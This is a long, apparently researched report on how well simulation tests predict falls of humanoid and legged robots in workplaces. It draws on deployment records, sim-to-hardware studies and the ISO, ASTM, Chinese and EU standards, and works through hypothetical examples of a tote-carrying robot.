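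Simulated results can differ from hardware results when a robot walks backwards. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested a training method meant to save energy. With one version of the training, the saving in simulation was largest for backward walking, but that saving disappeared on hardware, while the forward results were consistent with simulation. In *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026), a humanoid controller called SONIC fell short of its commanded distance by more when walking backwards than forwards on hardware. Simulation reproduced the shortfall only in a weaker form. A robot that carries totes has to back away from racks and conveyors, so it would be unwise to assume that a trend found in forward walking also holds in reverse.

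A trend can also disappear in simulation because the task is too easy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, both controllers scored almost perfectly in simulation, so those scores could not show the benefit of avoiding edges.

A failure threshold found in simulation sometimes holds on the real robot. In both simulation and hardware tests, Shi and colleagues' attack made ANYmal lose its balance when orientation errors were limited to 3 degrees, but not when they were limited to 2. A simulator can predict a threshold well if it models the cause of the failure accurately, and a sensor error is easier to model than a foot on the edge of a stair.

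Another problem with the claim is that a small error in a threshold can change the failure mode. Suppose the tote carrier climbs the 6-degree ramp all shift, and each climb needs a friction coefficient of 0.31 and a knee torque of 105 newton-metres. The floor's friction coefficient starts at 0.60 and falls by 0.05 an hour as dirt builds up. The knee motor's available torque starts at 120 newton-metres and falls by 3 an hour as the motor heats. The knee folds after 5 hours, before the floor becomes too slippery at 5.8 hours.

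Suppose the simulator sets friction 0.05 too low throughout. The simulated foot then slips after 4.8 hours, before the knee folds. That is within a quarter of an hour of the real failure, and both trends are correct, but engineers who relied on the simulation would replace the robot's soles and leave the knee unrepaired.

A trend is more trustworthy if it has an obvious physical cause that the simulator models and if it also appears in a few hardware tests on either side of the predicted boundary.

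### The falls that nobody checks

Most teams put a controller on the robot only after it passes in simulation. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their controller for the Booster T1 humanoid in two further simulators, MuJoCo and Webots, before using the real robot. This avoids breaking robots, but it creates a selection problem because nobody finds out whether the rejected controllers, or the conditions that looked dangerous in simulation, would have caused falls on the real robot.

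In the invented table, a cautious team would run the real robot only in the 80 conditions that passed in simulation. It would see eight failures and conclude that a simulated pass is right 90 percent of the time. But it could not tell what share of real failures simulation predicts, because it would not have tested the 20 conditions that failed in simulation. That share would be 71 percent (20 of 28) if the real robot failed in all 20, and zero (none of eight) if it passed in all 20.

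Published results often have this gap. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a system whose programs solved ten tasks in simulation and eight of those on the real robot. That supports trusting a pass in simulation, but it doesn't show how many programs that failed in simulation would have worked on the robot. Khor and Weng used a different group of controllers for the obstacle course because it was riskier for the robot. Zhu and colleagues report no hardware results for small boxes, the terrain where their two controllers' success rates in simulation differed most.

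Engineers' experience cannot fill the gap either. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports that engineers who tried a simulation tool said its failures matched those they had seen on real robots. But they could not judge from experience whether a real robot would avoid a simulated failure if it had never faced that situation.

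A false alarm in simulation can lead a team to reject a good controller, slow the robot down or spend weeks fixing a fault that exists only in the simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that such faults were frequent in simulated tests of robots handling objects. A robot would put an object down correctly, and the simulator would then miscalculate the contact and throw the object out of place. The benchmarks' own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way.

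Zhou and colleagues' software flags objects that move faster than gravity or contact with the robot could move them, then replays the episode with one simulator setting changed. Engineers could similarly replay a simulated fall with a different contact solver setting. If the tote carrier keeps walking in the replay, the fall may be a false alarm. Even if it falls again, the fall could still be a false alarm, because both runs use the same simulator.

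The direct remedy is to run some of the predicted failures on hardware, with a harness and padding. The team should pick them at random, because engineers will otherwise tend to choose the mildest. Suppose the team tests 8 of the 20 predicted failures and 6 are real, then tests 40 of the 80 predicted passes and 4 fail. Scaled up, these results give 15 real failures among the 20 and 8 among the 80, which reproduces the full table with 48 tests instead of 100. The estimate is rough, because with 6 real failures in a sample of 8, the number among all 20 could plausibly be from 9 to 18.

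*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo et al., 2026) presents a more selective way to choose tests. The method uses a few paired results to learn where the simulator is wrong, then looks for conditions that are likely to fail on the target system and differ from those already tested. In tests that included driving, robot arms and a Unitree Go2 following speed commands, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other selection methods. It suits a team looking for faults to fix. But because it favours likely failures, a team that wants to know the failure rate or the share of false alarms still needs some randomly chosen tests.

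Workplace records have a similar gap, since a plant will seldom send a robot where its tests predict a fall.

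## Failure records from factories and other workplaces

To check a test's predictions, engineers need to know how often the robot failed at work, how long it had been working and what went wrong. Companies with legged robots in plants have published hours, distances and numbers of parts moved, but much less about failures.

### Figure 02 at BMW

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of the company's Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where industrial arms welded them. It had about two seconds to place parts to within 5 millimetres. It ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and took an estimated 1.2 million steps.

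Figure set three targets: a cycle time of 84 seconds, all three parts placed correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles per shift, and no interventions. It does not report results against these targets or the number of falls. But it says "every intervention logged" shaped its later designs, so people evidently had to step in at times.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running time is about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds. At the target speed, those cycles would have taken 700 hours. The robot may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the assembly line or running trials, so these figures don't show that it was slow.

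The robot averaged about 240 cycles per ten-hour shift. The accuracy target therefore allowed about two failed cycles per shift, while the intervention target allowed no help. To meet both, the robot would have had to correct its own mistakes. Even with no falls in 1,250 hours, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the robot falls less than about once in 420 hours.

The forearm was the most common point of hardware failure. Its three joints shared a small, hot space with a circuit board that relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the computer. Figure calls the hardware failures "minimal" but does not say how many there were.

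### Digit's hours, totes and barriers

In 2026, as it prepared to go public, Agility Robotics reported that its Digit robots had logged more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). That is about 50 times Figure 02's running time at BMW.

The total is hard to interpret. GeekWire reported "more than 65,000 hours" in June 2026, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) gave the same figure in November. Either the robots worked little in those five months or Agility did not update the number. It is also unclear whether the total includes time when robots stood idle.

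The number of working sites is uncertain too. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility operates in nine customer facilities. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog post, describes the nine as "committed" facilities and counts only one deployment that a customer has confirmed. 65,000 hours on nine different floors would be better evidence of robustness than the same hours on one or two.

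The best-documented site is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Digit lifts totes from wheeled robots there and puts them on conveyors, much like the tote carrier's job but without a known ramp. Agility Robotics announced the site's main milestone in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*. According to *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reaching 100,000 totes took about 17 months, with an average of 196 totes a day and a task accuracy of about 98 percent.

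If each tote counts as one task, 98 percent accuracy means about 2,000 failures, or four a day. Those could be anything from a missed grip to a fall, and a plant manager would need to know which. Crowe's article and the articles from Claims Journal and MoveTheNeedle.news give no figures for falls, uptime or injuries.

Even a record of no injuries would be weak evidence that Digit balances well, because every model before Digit 5 had to work behind physical barriers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that customers could not surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. The company is designing Digit 5 to work near people without barriers and to stop or sit down if someone comes too close. It will have redesigned legs and weigh 129 kilograms, about twice as much as the average humanoid. Older models' hours of operation therefore don't reliably indicate how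 often Digit 5 will fall, and a fall near a person could be much worse than one behind a barrier.

Uptime would not be a good substitute for a count of falls. In the conference talk *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, Agility engineers Bogle and Corpuz (2026) prioritize fast repair over preventing failures. That makes sense for keeping a warehouse running, but a robot that fell once in an 80-hour week and was back at work five minutes later would still have an uptime of 99.9 percent.

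### Factory trials in China

In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), PIABOT Robotics says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics plant. Xinhua does not explain what counted as an error or whether the G2 walks on legs. If it stands on a wheeled base, the result has no bearing on falls.

The robot averaged one task every 12.6 seconds, so the tasks were short and probably very similar. By the usual bound for a run without failures, a robot that averages up to three errors a shift could plausibly complete one shift without errors. A month of shifts without errors would be much stronger evidence, especially if it included different operators, parts and lighting.

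Another company, Aitu, reports that its robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97 percent of the time in garment factories, which means about 30 failures in every 1,000 attempts. The 97 percent figure covers only one product category and one type of fabric. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots can handle individual steps but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

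Xinhua describes walking and navigation as more mature than handling objects. It also lists problems that a laboratory may not reproduce, including dust and reflections that interfere with sensing, and the heat and wear of continuous operation.

### Falls across the Spot fleet

Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* puts Spot's mean time between falls at "hundreds of hours" with an older controller, which compared dozens of possible plans and chose the best. In a plant with two eight-hour shifts a day, a mean of 300 hours would be about one fall every 19 working days, and a mean of 900 hours about one every 56. The company does not say whether the estimate comes from customers' sites or its own tests.

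The newer controller uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to guide the planning. Boston Dynamics reports that this controller made falls less likely, including on very slippery ground, but gives no new fall rate. The company also reports that Spot robots had walked more than 250,000 kilometres in total, but doesn't say how many times they fell.

A low fall rate for each robot can still mean many falls across a fleet. Boston Dynamics' product page *Spot* reports that customers have over 1,500 of the robots. If each walked for ten hours a week and fell once in 300 hours, the fleet would have 50 falls a week. IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots* reported that falls were becoming more frequent and more visible when 1,100 Spots were in use. Spot can get up by itself, so a log of interventions could leave out many of its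 falls.

Boston Dynamics tests a new controller in simulation before sending it to customers, for example by lowering the friction until the robot can no longer cross reliably. It then installs the controller on an in-house fleet that runs day and night, indoors and outdoors, for a combined total of more than 2,000 hours a week. At one fall per 300 hours, this fleet would have about 27 falls in four weeks, or roughly 8,000 hours. A controller that halved the rate would have about 13, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 25. A plant with one robot working 80 hours a week would need nearly two years to log 8,000 hours, and the controller would probably have changed by then.

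When a robot falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in simulation. If they succeed, they add it to the conditions used for training or testing. This method starts from falls that have already happened, and it leaves out those the simulator cannot reproduce.

It would therefore be useful to know what share of falls engineers can recreate in the simulator, but Boston Dynamics does not publish it. If engineers could recreate 60 out of 100, no sweep in that simulator could have predicted the other 40. A sweep would probably have predicted fewer than 60, because it is easier to recreate a fall from a log than to think of the right conditions beforehand.

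One of its examples shows why it can be hard to guess which conditions to test. On a routine inspection at a customer's site, Spot had to step over the edge of a container meant to catch spilled liquid, where the floor might be wet or greasy. Testing a step and a slippery floor separately could miss the danger of landing on grease with one leg still in the air.

### A hip motor that overheats after half an hour

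Some failures appear only after long periods of ordinary movement. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a version of the Unitree Go2 with wheels in place of feet. The researchers drove it by remote control along a 2.8-kilometre outdoor course in Tsukuba, Japan, using the manufacturer's controller. The robot overheated and stopped after 36 minutes on the first day and 26 minutes on the second. In a separate test on flat ground, it stopped after 34 minutes, when its hottest motor reached 84°C.

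The cause was a slow change in posture. The wheels cannot steer, and as the robot rolled straight ahead, its legs gradually spread outwards. The hip motors had to work harder to hold the legs, and these motors cool poorly because they sit inside the body. When the robot turned, it lifted its feet and its legs returned to their normal position.

A short indoor circuit with frequent turns might therefore not trigger the fault, while a long, straight warehouse aisle would. Simulation could also miss it, because training episodes for the researchers' walking controllers lasted 40 seconds and standard simulators don't model how heat builds up in a motor.

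Matsuzawa and colleagues trained a new controller to lift the feet regularly even when travelling straight. In the flat-ground comparison, its hottest motor levelled off at around 60°C, and the robot ran for 51 minutes without overheating. The average squared torque, a guide to heat output, fell by about 60 percent at the hips but rose by 15 percent across all the joints, so a tester who measured only the total would have preferred the controller that overheated.

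The robot then completed the 2.8-kilometre course in all six autonomous runs, each lasting more than an hour. The weather was much colder than in the first runs, so the flat-ground test is the fairer comparison. Operators intervened in two of the six runs, once to remove a road cone that blocked the route where the team had switched off obstacle avoidance, and once to press the emergency stop because of an oncoming vehicle.

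The robot's success rate therefore depends on what counts as success. It finished all six runs, but only four without help. In one of those four, it collided with another robot, their wheels became tangled, and its motors heated sharply before it got free.

### Which tests would have found these failures?

The table sorts the reported problems by cause. It includes both failures that happened and risks that engineers or companies have identified from their work.

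| Cause | Reported problem | Would friction, slope and joint tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Spot's falls (Boston Dynamics) | Many of them, if the tests combine slippery floors with edges and steps |
| Joint heat | Go2-W's hip motors (Matsuzawa and colleagues) | Only if the robot runs for half an hour or more |
| Wiring and electronics | Figure 02's forearm (Figure) | No |
| Network | Unreliable Wi-Fi (Bogle and Corpuz) | No |
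| Perception | Dust and reflections (Xinhua) | No |
| Navigation | A blocked route and an oncoming vehicle (Matsuzawa and colleagues) | No |
| Task | Failed tote tasks (钛媒体) and fabric that did not separate (Xinhua) | Mostly not |

Friction, slope and joint tests directly address only the problems in the first two rows. The sources rarely report how often each problem occurred, so we can't tell what share of failures these tests would miss. The problems also differ in severity. A 129-kilogram robot that falls could kill someone, while a robot that fails to separate two pieces of cloth loses a few seconds.

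Tests that disable a joint can show what happens after a part fails, but not how soon it will fail. A tester could switch off a humanoid's wrist mid-lift to see whether the robot drops the load or loses its balance. The tester would have to run the arms for hundreds of hours to discover that the wrist electronics are the robot's weakest part.

The same cause can also have different effects on different robots. When Go2-W's hip motor overheated, the robot stopped on its four wheels. If a biped's knee motor shuts down mid-step, the robot will probably fall. A plant's records should therefore list the cause and the outcome separately, or a fall caused by heat may be logged as a balance problem.

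Network or perception problems can also contribute to a fall. Bogle and Corpuz warn that movement makes an unstable connection worse. If the tote carrier's balance depends only on its onboard computer, losing Wi-Fi should not topple it, but it may have to stop where it is, perhaps on the ramp with a full tote. Testers could cut the connection at several points along the route and check whether the robot can stop and stand safely at each one.

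### What the published records leave out

Companies choose what to publish, and they have reasons to publish good news. Figure's account of the BMW deployment ends with an invitation to apply for jobs there, and Agility was seeking investors when it released its operating hours. A company that is hiring or seeking investment has little reason to report how many times its robots fell, though the numbers it does publish may still be accurate.

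Videos have the opposite bias, because people share falls far more readily than hours of uneventful work. In 2023, a clip of Digit collapsing as it stacked boxes at a trade show spread widely online. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* describes that year in humanoids as mostly staged performances, weak demonstrations and falls. Such clips can show ways that robots fail, but not how often they fail, because nobody counts the uneventful hours that go unshared.

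Engineers expect some falls when robots do real work. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are learning to fall well* quotes Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, who calls falls on the job "a sign that you're not staging things." A company that reports no falls may have a very good robot, or it may have chosen easy work or not counted carefully.

A robot's record can look broader than it is when the robot repeats a narrow task. Figure estimates that its robot walked more than 200 miles (320 kilometres) at BMW. Spread across 30,000 cycles, that is only about 11 metres per cycle, probably back and forth over the same small area. The distance is good evidence that the legs can withstand many short steps, but very little evidence of how the robot would cope with a ramp or an oil patch.

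Plants also choose the floors their robots walk on, and sometimes change them. Suppose the tote carrier falls four times on the ramp in its first month, and the manager then sends it by a level route. If it doesn't fall again all year, its recorded fall rate will drop from four a month to zero, even though the robot is no better on ramps. To interpret the record, an engineer would need a dated log of changes to the route, the floor and the controller.

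Unreported interventions can hide failures in the same way. A worker who sees the robot hesitate beside an oil patch may steer it around or mop the floor, and log nothing. But not every intervention prevents a failure. Matsuzawa and colleagues cite an earlier 8.3-kilometre test of a robot with wheels on its legs, in which people intervened because of localization errors and route-planning failures, and also as a safety precaution. Some of the precautionary interventions may have been unnecessary. Recording the reason for each intervention would help engineers tell which ones prevented failures, though they would still have to guess what the robot would have done if left alone.

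### Matching predictions with failures in a plant

None of these published accounts compares predictions made before deployment with later failures in a plant. Boston Dynamics comes closest by recreating real falls in simulation, but it does not report how many of those falls its earlier tests had predicted. The paired laboratory experiments are better controlled, but they cover short trials under conditions that researchers chose.

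A plant could make the comparison itself. Suppose the tote carrier makes 100,000 trips a year, 1,000 of them on a wet ramp, and tests predict one fall per 100 trips on the ramp and one per 20,000 elsewhere. The plant would then expect about 15 falls a year, 10 on the ramp and about 5 elsewhere.

If the plant then records 15 falls, 14 of them at the conveyor, the total is close to the prediction even though the tests overestimated the danger of the ramp and missed a serious problem at the conveyor. The plant can find this out only if it records where each fall happened and the condition of the floor, the load and the motors at the time. It also needs to count the trips made in each condition, including the uneventful ones.

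A prediction can also seem wrong because people acted on it. If the manager reads the test results and keeps the ramp dry, the ten predicted falls won't happen. Engineers should therefore write down each prediction before deployment, note any change the plant makes because of it, and check the prediction only against trips made under the conditions it described.

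## What standards and regulators ask of the tests

A plant manager may prefer to buy a robot that already meets a standard rather than design a test programme. A performance standard specifies how to measure something, such as the steepest slope a robot can climb, so that buyers can compare results. A safety standard sets out what a manufacturer must show before people work near the robot.

A robot can perform well and still be dangerous. The tote carrier performs well if it climbs a 15-degree ramp in every trial, but its safety also depends on whether anyone could be standing at the bottom when it eventually falls. At the end of 2026, legged robots have an international performance standard but no finished international safety standard.

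### ISO's test methods for walking

ISO (2026) approved the first international standard for legged locomotion, ISO 18646-5, on 24 July. It covers robots with two, four or more legs, and testers can use it to evaluate a complete robot, check a sample of a product or decide whether to accept a delivery. 李 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, explains that the tests include stairs, slopes and obstacles because a robot that walks well on flat ground may not cope with them. The report also lists perception and decision-making among the abilities assessed, but ISO mentions only locomotion in its summary.

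The standard should make suppliers' figures easier to compare. Qiao Bo, who convenes ISO's study group on legged robots, says in an interview with the newspaper 经济日报, *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (2026), that companies used to test in their own ways and get results that did not match. Qiao partly blames a lack of tests that isolate one influence at a time. Such tests give results that are easier to repeat, but they miss the falls that happen only when conditions combine, as when the tote carrier meets oil on the ramp.

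Suppliers also have some choice of tests. According to ISO, the final draft does not specify which kinds of performance to test for a particular type of robot. A supplier could test a robot on slopes but not on stairs and still follow the standard, so a buyer should ask which tests the supplier ran.

ISO states that the standard is "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements." The standard also belongs to a series for service robots, while a robot that carries totes in a factory is an industrial robot. A buyer can still write its tests into a purchase contract. 经济日报 reports that China's CR certification scheme for robots already uses some of the standard's measures, and the World Humanoid Robot Games used the standard's methods for scoring.

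### ASTM's proposed stability test

ASTM is developing a test of how well legged robots withstand disturbances. Bowen Weng chairs the subcommittee on legged robots and led the study that struck Digit with a compressed-air ram. In Robotics 24/7's *ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots* (2023), he argues that balance is a reasonable place to start because it has been the main challenge for legged robots for decades. ASTM registered the project in June 2023, but its project page shows no ballot. ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists this one proposal and no active standards. Suppliers can follow the draft but can't yet claim to meet a published standard.

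A finished test would need a rule for how many trials are enough. ASTM already has one for the robots that emergency services use. Its *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) requires at least 10 runs without a fault, 20 with one or 30 with three to show 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since eight clean runs would be enough. But 80 percent reliability would allow the tote carrier 40 failed trips in a 200-trip shift. Showing 99.9 percent reliability with the same confidence would take about 1,600 clean trips.

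### The unfinished safety standard

ISO is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. It covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It addresses hazards from normal use and from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. For the tote carrier, such misuse might include a worker overfilling a tote.

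The draft excludes robots that a person steers continuously, robots that people ride or wear, and floor-cleaning robots. It also excludes some hazards, such as extreme climates, explosive gas or dust, and dangerous loads like acid or molten metal. If the tote carrier moved to a frozen-food warehouse, for example, the standard would still apply to the robot but would not cover the hazards of working in a freezer.

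Part 1 covers the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integration, meaning how a plant fits the robot into a particular job. Much of the danger on the tote carrier's route comes from the plant, including the ramp, oil from the forklift and the places where people walk, so a robot that met Part 1 could still be unsafe on that route.

ISO lists Part 1 as a committee draft under review, with an ISO-wide vote and final approval still to come. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the drafting. That timeline points to completion in mid-2028. In December 2026, Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* reported that international safety standards for humanoids were still in development.

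Some published accounts are wrong about the standard's publication. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026), for example, dates it to May 2025. A buyer should be wary of any supplier that claims to comply with the standard already.

The finished standard may not settle which tests to run. Novanta says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This leaves room for new kinds of controller, but a manufacturer might also choose an easy test. The IEEE report *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) suggests that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. It warns that the three bodies could otherwise produce conflicting requirements. A threshold such as "no more than one fall in 10,000 hours" would mean little without an agreed way to measure it.

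### China's six national standards

China's first national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准* (2026) lists five sets of technical requirements, covering general rules, perception, decision-making, motion control and handling, plus a specification for simulation test platforms. All six are voluntary, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026).

E Lei, whose organization led the drafting of the motion-control standard, explains the main figures in 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), another newspaper interview.

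| Quantity | Figure in the standards | What it leaves open for the tote carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s (advised) | How hard the robot lands if it falls |
| Top stable walking speed | At least 1 m/s | Walking with a load or on a ramp, since the figure is for an unloaded robot on flat ground |
| One-armed grasping | 90% success with rigid objects, 85% with soft or fragile ones | Whether a failed grasp also upsets the robot's balance |
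| Moving heavy objects | 15 kg or more (advised) | Balance while carrying the load over oil |
| Updates on the body's state | At least 200 a second | Whether the readings are accurate |
| Whole-body motion calculation | At most 20 ms per cycle | The total delay from sensing to movement |

E Lei describes the figures as minimums. At 90 percent success, a robot that made 200 grasps in a shift would fail 20 times, which few plants would accept.

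The speed limit reduces the harm from a collision much more than the harm from a fall. A 66-kilogram robot has about 8 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 metres per second and 33 joules at 1 metre per second. If the robot topples and its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, the fall releases about 580 joules.

A robot could finish each calculation within the 20-millisecond limit and still have a total delay of 40 milliseconds after its sensors, data links and motors add their own delays. In the *SONIC-K1* simulations, falls became far more common when the delay rose from 20 to 40 milliseconds.

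### Does a simulated pass have to match hardware?

北京日报 compares the simulation specification to a "virtual exam hall" where every company faces the same scenes and rules. These shared conditions make results comparable, but not necessarily correct.

The published accounts of the specification don't mention any requirement to validate the simulator against hardware. RFID世界网 reports that the standards establish a repeatable and verifiable test system, but a simulator can produce the same wrong result every time. A buyer should treat a pass under the specification as only a simulation result unless the supplier also shows how its simulated failures compare with real ones.

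Other Chinese standards might fill the gap. One is YD/T 6770, an industry standard that took effect on 1 June 2026. 郭 (2026), in *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*, reports that it sets out how to run benchmark tests for AI-controlled robots in both simulated and real environments. These tests could produce the paired results that validation needs, but only if testers use the same conditions in both environments.

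*具身智能机器人仿真技术通用要求* (2025), a draft from the Shanghai trade association 上海市人工智能技术协会, has sections on simulated faults, sensor noise and the transfer from simulation to reality. Drafting of seven national standards for humanoid test methods, including one for motion control, began in August 2026, according to Zhitong Finance's *Preparation of national standards for a series of test methods*. A comparison of simulation results with hardware would fit in that series.

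### What EU law requires without a finished standard

The EU's Machinery Regulation is a law that applies from 20 January 2027, whether or not the standards are ready. A manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, meet the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements, document how it did so, declare that the machine complies and attach the CE mark. The requirements cover the risk of a machine falling over but don't specify what range of friction to test, how hard to push the machine or how many trials to run.

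Manufacturers usually fill in such details with a harmonized standard, a European standard that the EU has officially recognized. If a machine meets one, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that no harmonized standard yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* (2026) shows that work on a European version of ISO's safety standard began in January 2026.

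Until that work is finished, each manufacturer has to justify its own tests. The tote carrier's manufacturer might need to explain in its documents why the tested friction range covers the floors where the robot will work, and why 100 trials were enough. Two manufacturers could give different answers and both sell their robots legally, at least until an accident or inspection puts one of the answers in doubt.

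The Regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and perform safety functions. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a balance controller that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory.

Le Fil Robotique also points out that the same humanoid could come under different standards on a production line and as a service robot. It advises buyers to define where the robot will work, what it will do and which people it will encounter before they talk to a manufacturer. The CE mark doesn't cover the plant's own legal duties once the robot is in use.

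### How should a plant decide that a robot is safe enough?

Engineers disagree about whether to rely on a fixed list of tests, on formal guarantees or on gradual release into the plant.

A fixed list of tests is the easiest to apply because every supplier faces the same slopes, loads and pushes, and a buyer can repeat the tests on delivery. E Lei argues for national figures for a similar reason. Companies have counted the items a robot sorts per hour in different ways, so buyers could not compare the results.

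Kolhar, a test engineer at Figure who writes in a personal capacity, argues that test lists are inadequate for robots that learn by reinforcement, because nobody can list everything such a robot might do. The argument is most convincing for robots that keep learning at work. A plant can freeze a walking controller and test that version, but the controller will still meet just as many floors, loads and faults, and a supplier can train a robot to pass a published list. Testers could keep the list and add combinations drawn at random on the day. The results would be harder to repeat exactly, but suppliers would find it harder to train for the test.

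Kolhar prefers broad statistical testing, adversarial tests and formal guarantees (mathematical proofs that a robot will never do certain things). Daniele Pucci, the head of the Italian robot maker Generative Bionics, told Robotics & Automation News that being clever on average does not guarantee safety in the worst case.

A proof applies only to a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. If the ramp is more slippery than the model assumes, a proof that the tote carrier will stay upright no longer holds. It is more realistic to prove something simpler, for example that a separate safety system keeps the robot away from people.

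Suppose the tote carrier is 1.63 metres tall, walks at 0.5 metres per second and needs one second to detect a person and come to a stable stop. In that second, the robot covers up to 0.5 metres and a person walking towards it covers about 1.6. If the robot then topples forwards, it reaches roughly another 1.6 metres. So the system would have to react when the person was still about 3.7 metres away. That would work in an open hall, but in a narrow aisle the robot would keep stopping. The guarantee also depends on the sensors detecting the person and on the robot being able to stop on an oily floor.

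In a staged release, the robot starts in a fenced cell, then might move to an aisle that people enter only at set times, and later to a shared floor. The main argument for this is that nobody can predict every condition in a plant, and the fence protects people while unexpected ones emerge. Agility plans to ship Digit 5, its first model designed to work without barriers, in 2027. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes extra protection from another company, FORT Robotics, including a handheld device for stopping a robot and systems that give it information its own sensors can't. The robot would still have to stay balanced when stopped with the device.

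Critics worry that companies will remove the fences too soon. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, although the safety standards are far from ready. Koetsier adds that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. A long record in a fenced cell is better evidence, but the cell has no passing carts or people, so the robot may be less reliable on a shared floor.

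A plant can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what the robot must achieve at each stage, and by moving it back a stage after a change to its controller or route. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours, the plant would need about 3,000 hours without a fall. Four robots working 80 hours a week each would log that in a little over nine weeks.

Even that may not justify removing the fence. At that rate, ten robots each working 4,000 hours a year could fall up to 40 times a year. If someone is within reach 2 percent of the time, the plant could expect a fall near a person almost every year. The real risk could be higher, since people and carts are likely to bump into the robot.

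A plant could combine these approaches for the tote carrier. Fixed tests would reject poor robots cheaply, and a separate safety system would limit the harm from any remaining falls. The hours the robot operates behind a fence would then help the plant decide whether to let people into the area.

### What a plant can ask a supplier for

A plant does not have to wait for the standards, because it can put its own requirements in the purchase contract.

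| Evidence | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Performance tests | Which ISO 18646-5 tests the supplier ran, which it left out, and the load and floor friction in each |
| Combined conditions | Success rates for every tested combination of friction, slope, load and motor strength, with the ranges used in training |
| Physical trials | The number of trials and falls in each condition, what counted as a fall, and which controller version the robot ran |
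| Simulation | Paired results from simulation and hardware, including some conditions in which the simulated robot failed |
| Stopping | Emergency stops in mid-stride, on the ramp and with a full tote |
| Work record | Hours, falls and interventions at each site, with the age of the robots and whether they worked behind a fence |
| Legal documents | The risk assessment, the intended use and the edition of each standard the supplier relies on |
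| Software updates | Which tests the supplier repeats before it sends out a new controller |

A supplier may prefer to give a single reliability figure, such as mean time between failures. 上海市人工智能行业协会's *人形机器人平均无故障工作时间测试与评定* (2025), another Shanghai draft, covers how to test this for humanoids. The figure could help plan maintenance, but it is a poor measure of safety if a loose cable and a fall each count as one failure, so the plant should ask the supplier to report falls separately.

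A buyer could also ask for tests by an outside laboratory. Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German research institute, offers independent analyses of humanoids to manufacturers and users. The criteria it names include energy efficiency, cleanroom compatibility and data security, so the buyer would need to check whether the institute also tests balance.

The plant should also run its own acceptance test on the real route, with full totes and a wet ramp for a realistic share of the trips. If the robot makes 300 trips without a fall, which takes a shift and a half, its fall rate is probably below 1 percent. That could still mean up to two falls a shift. Five days of double shifts without a fall, or 2,000 trips, would lower the limit to 0.15 percent, or about one fall every three shifts.
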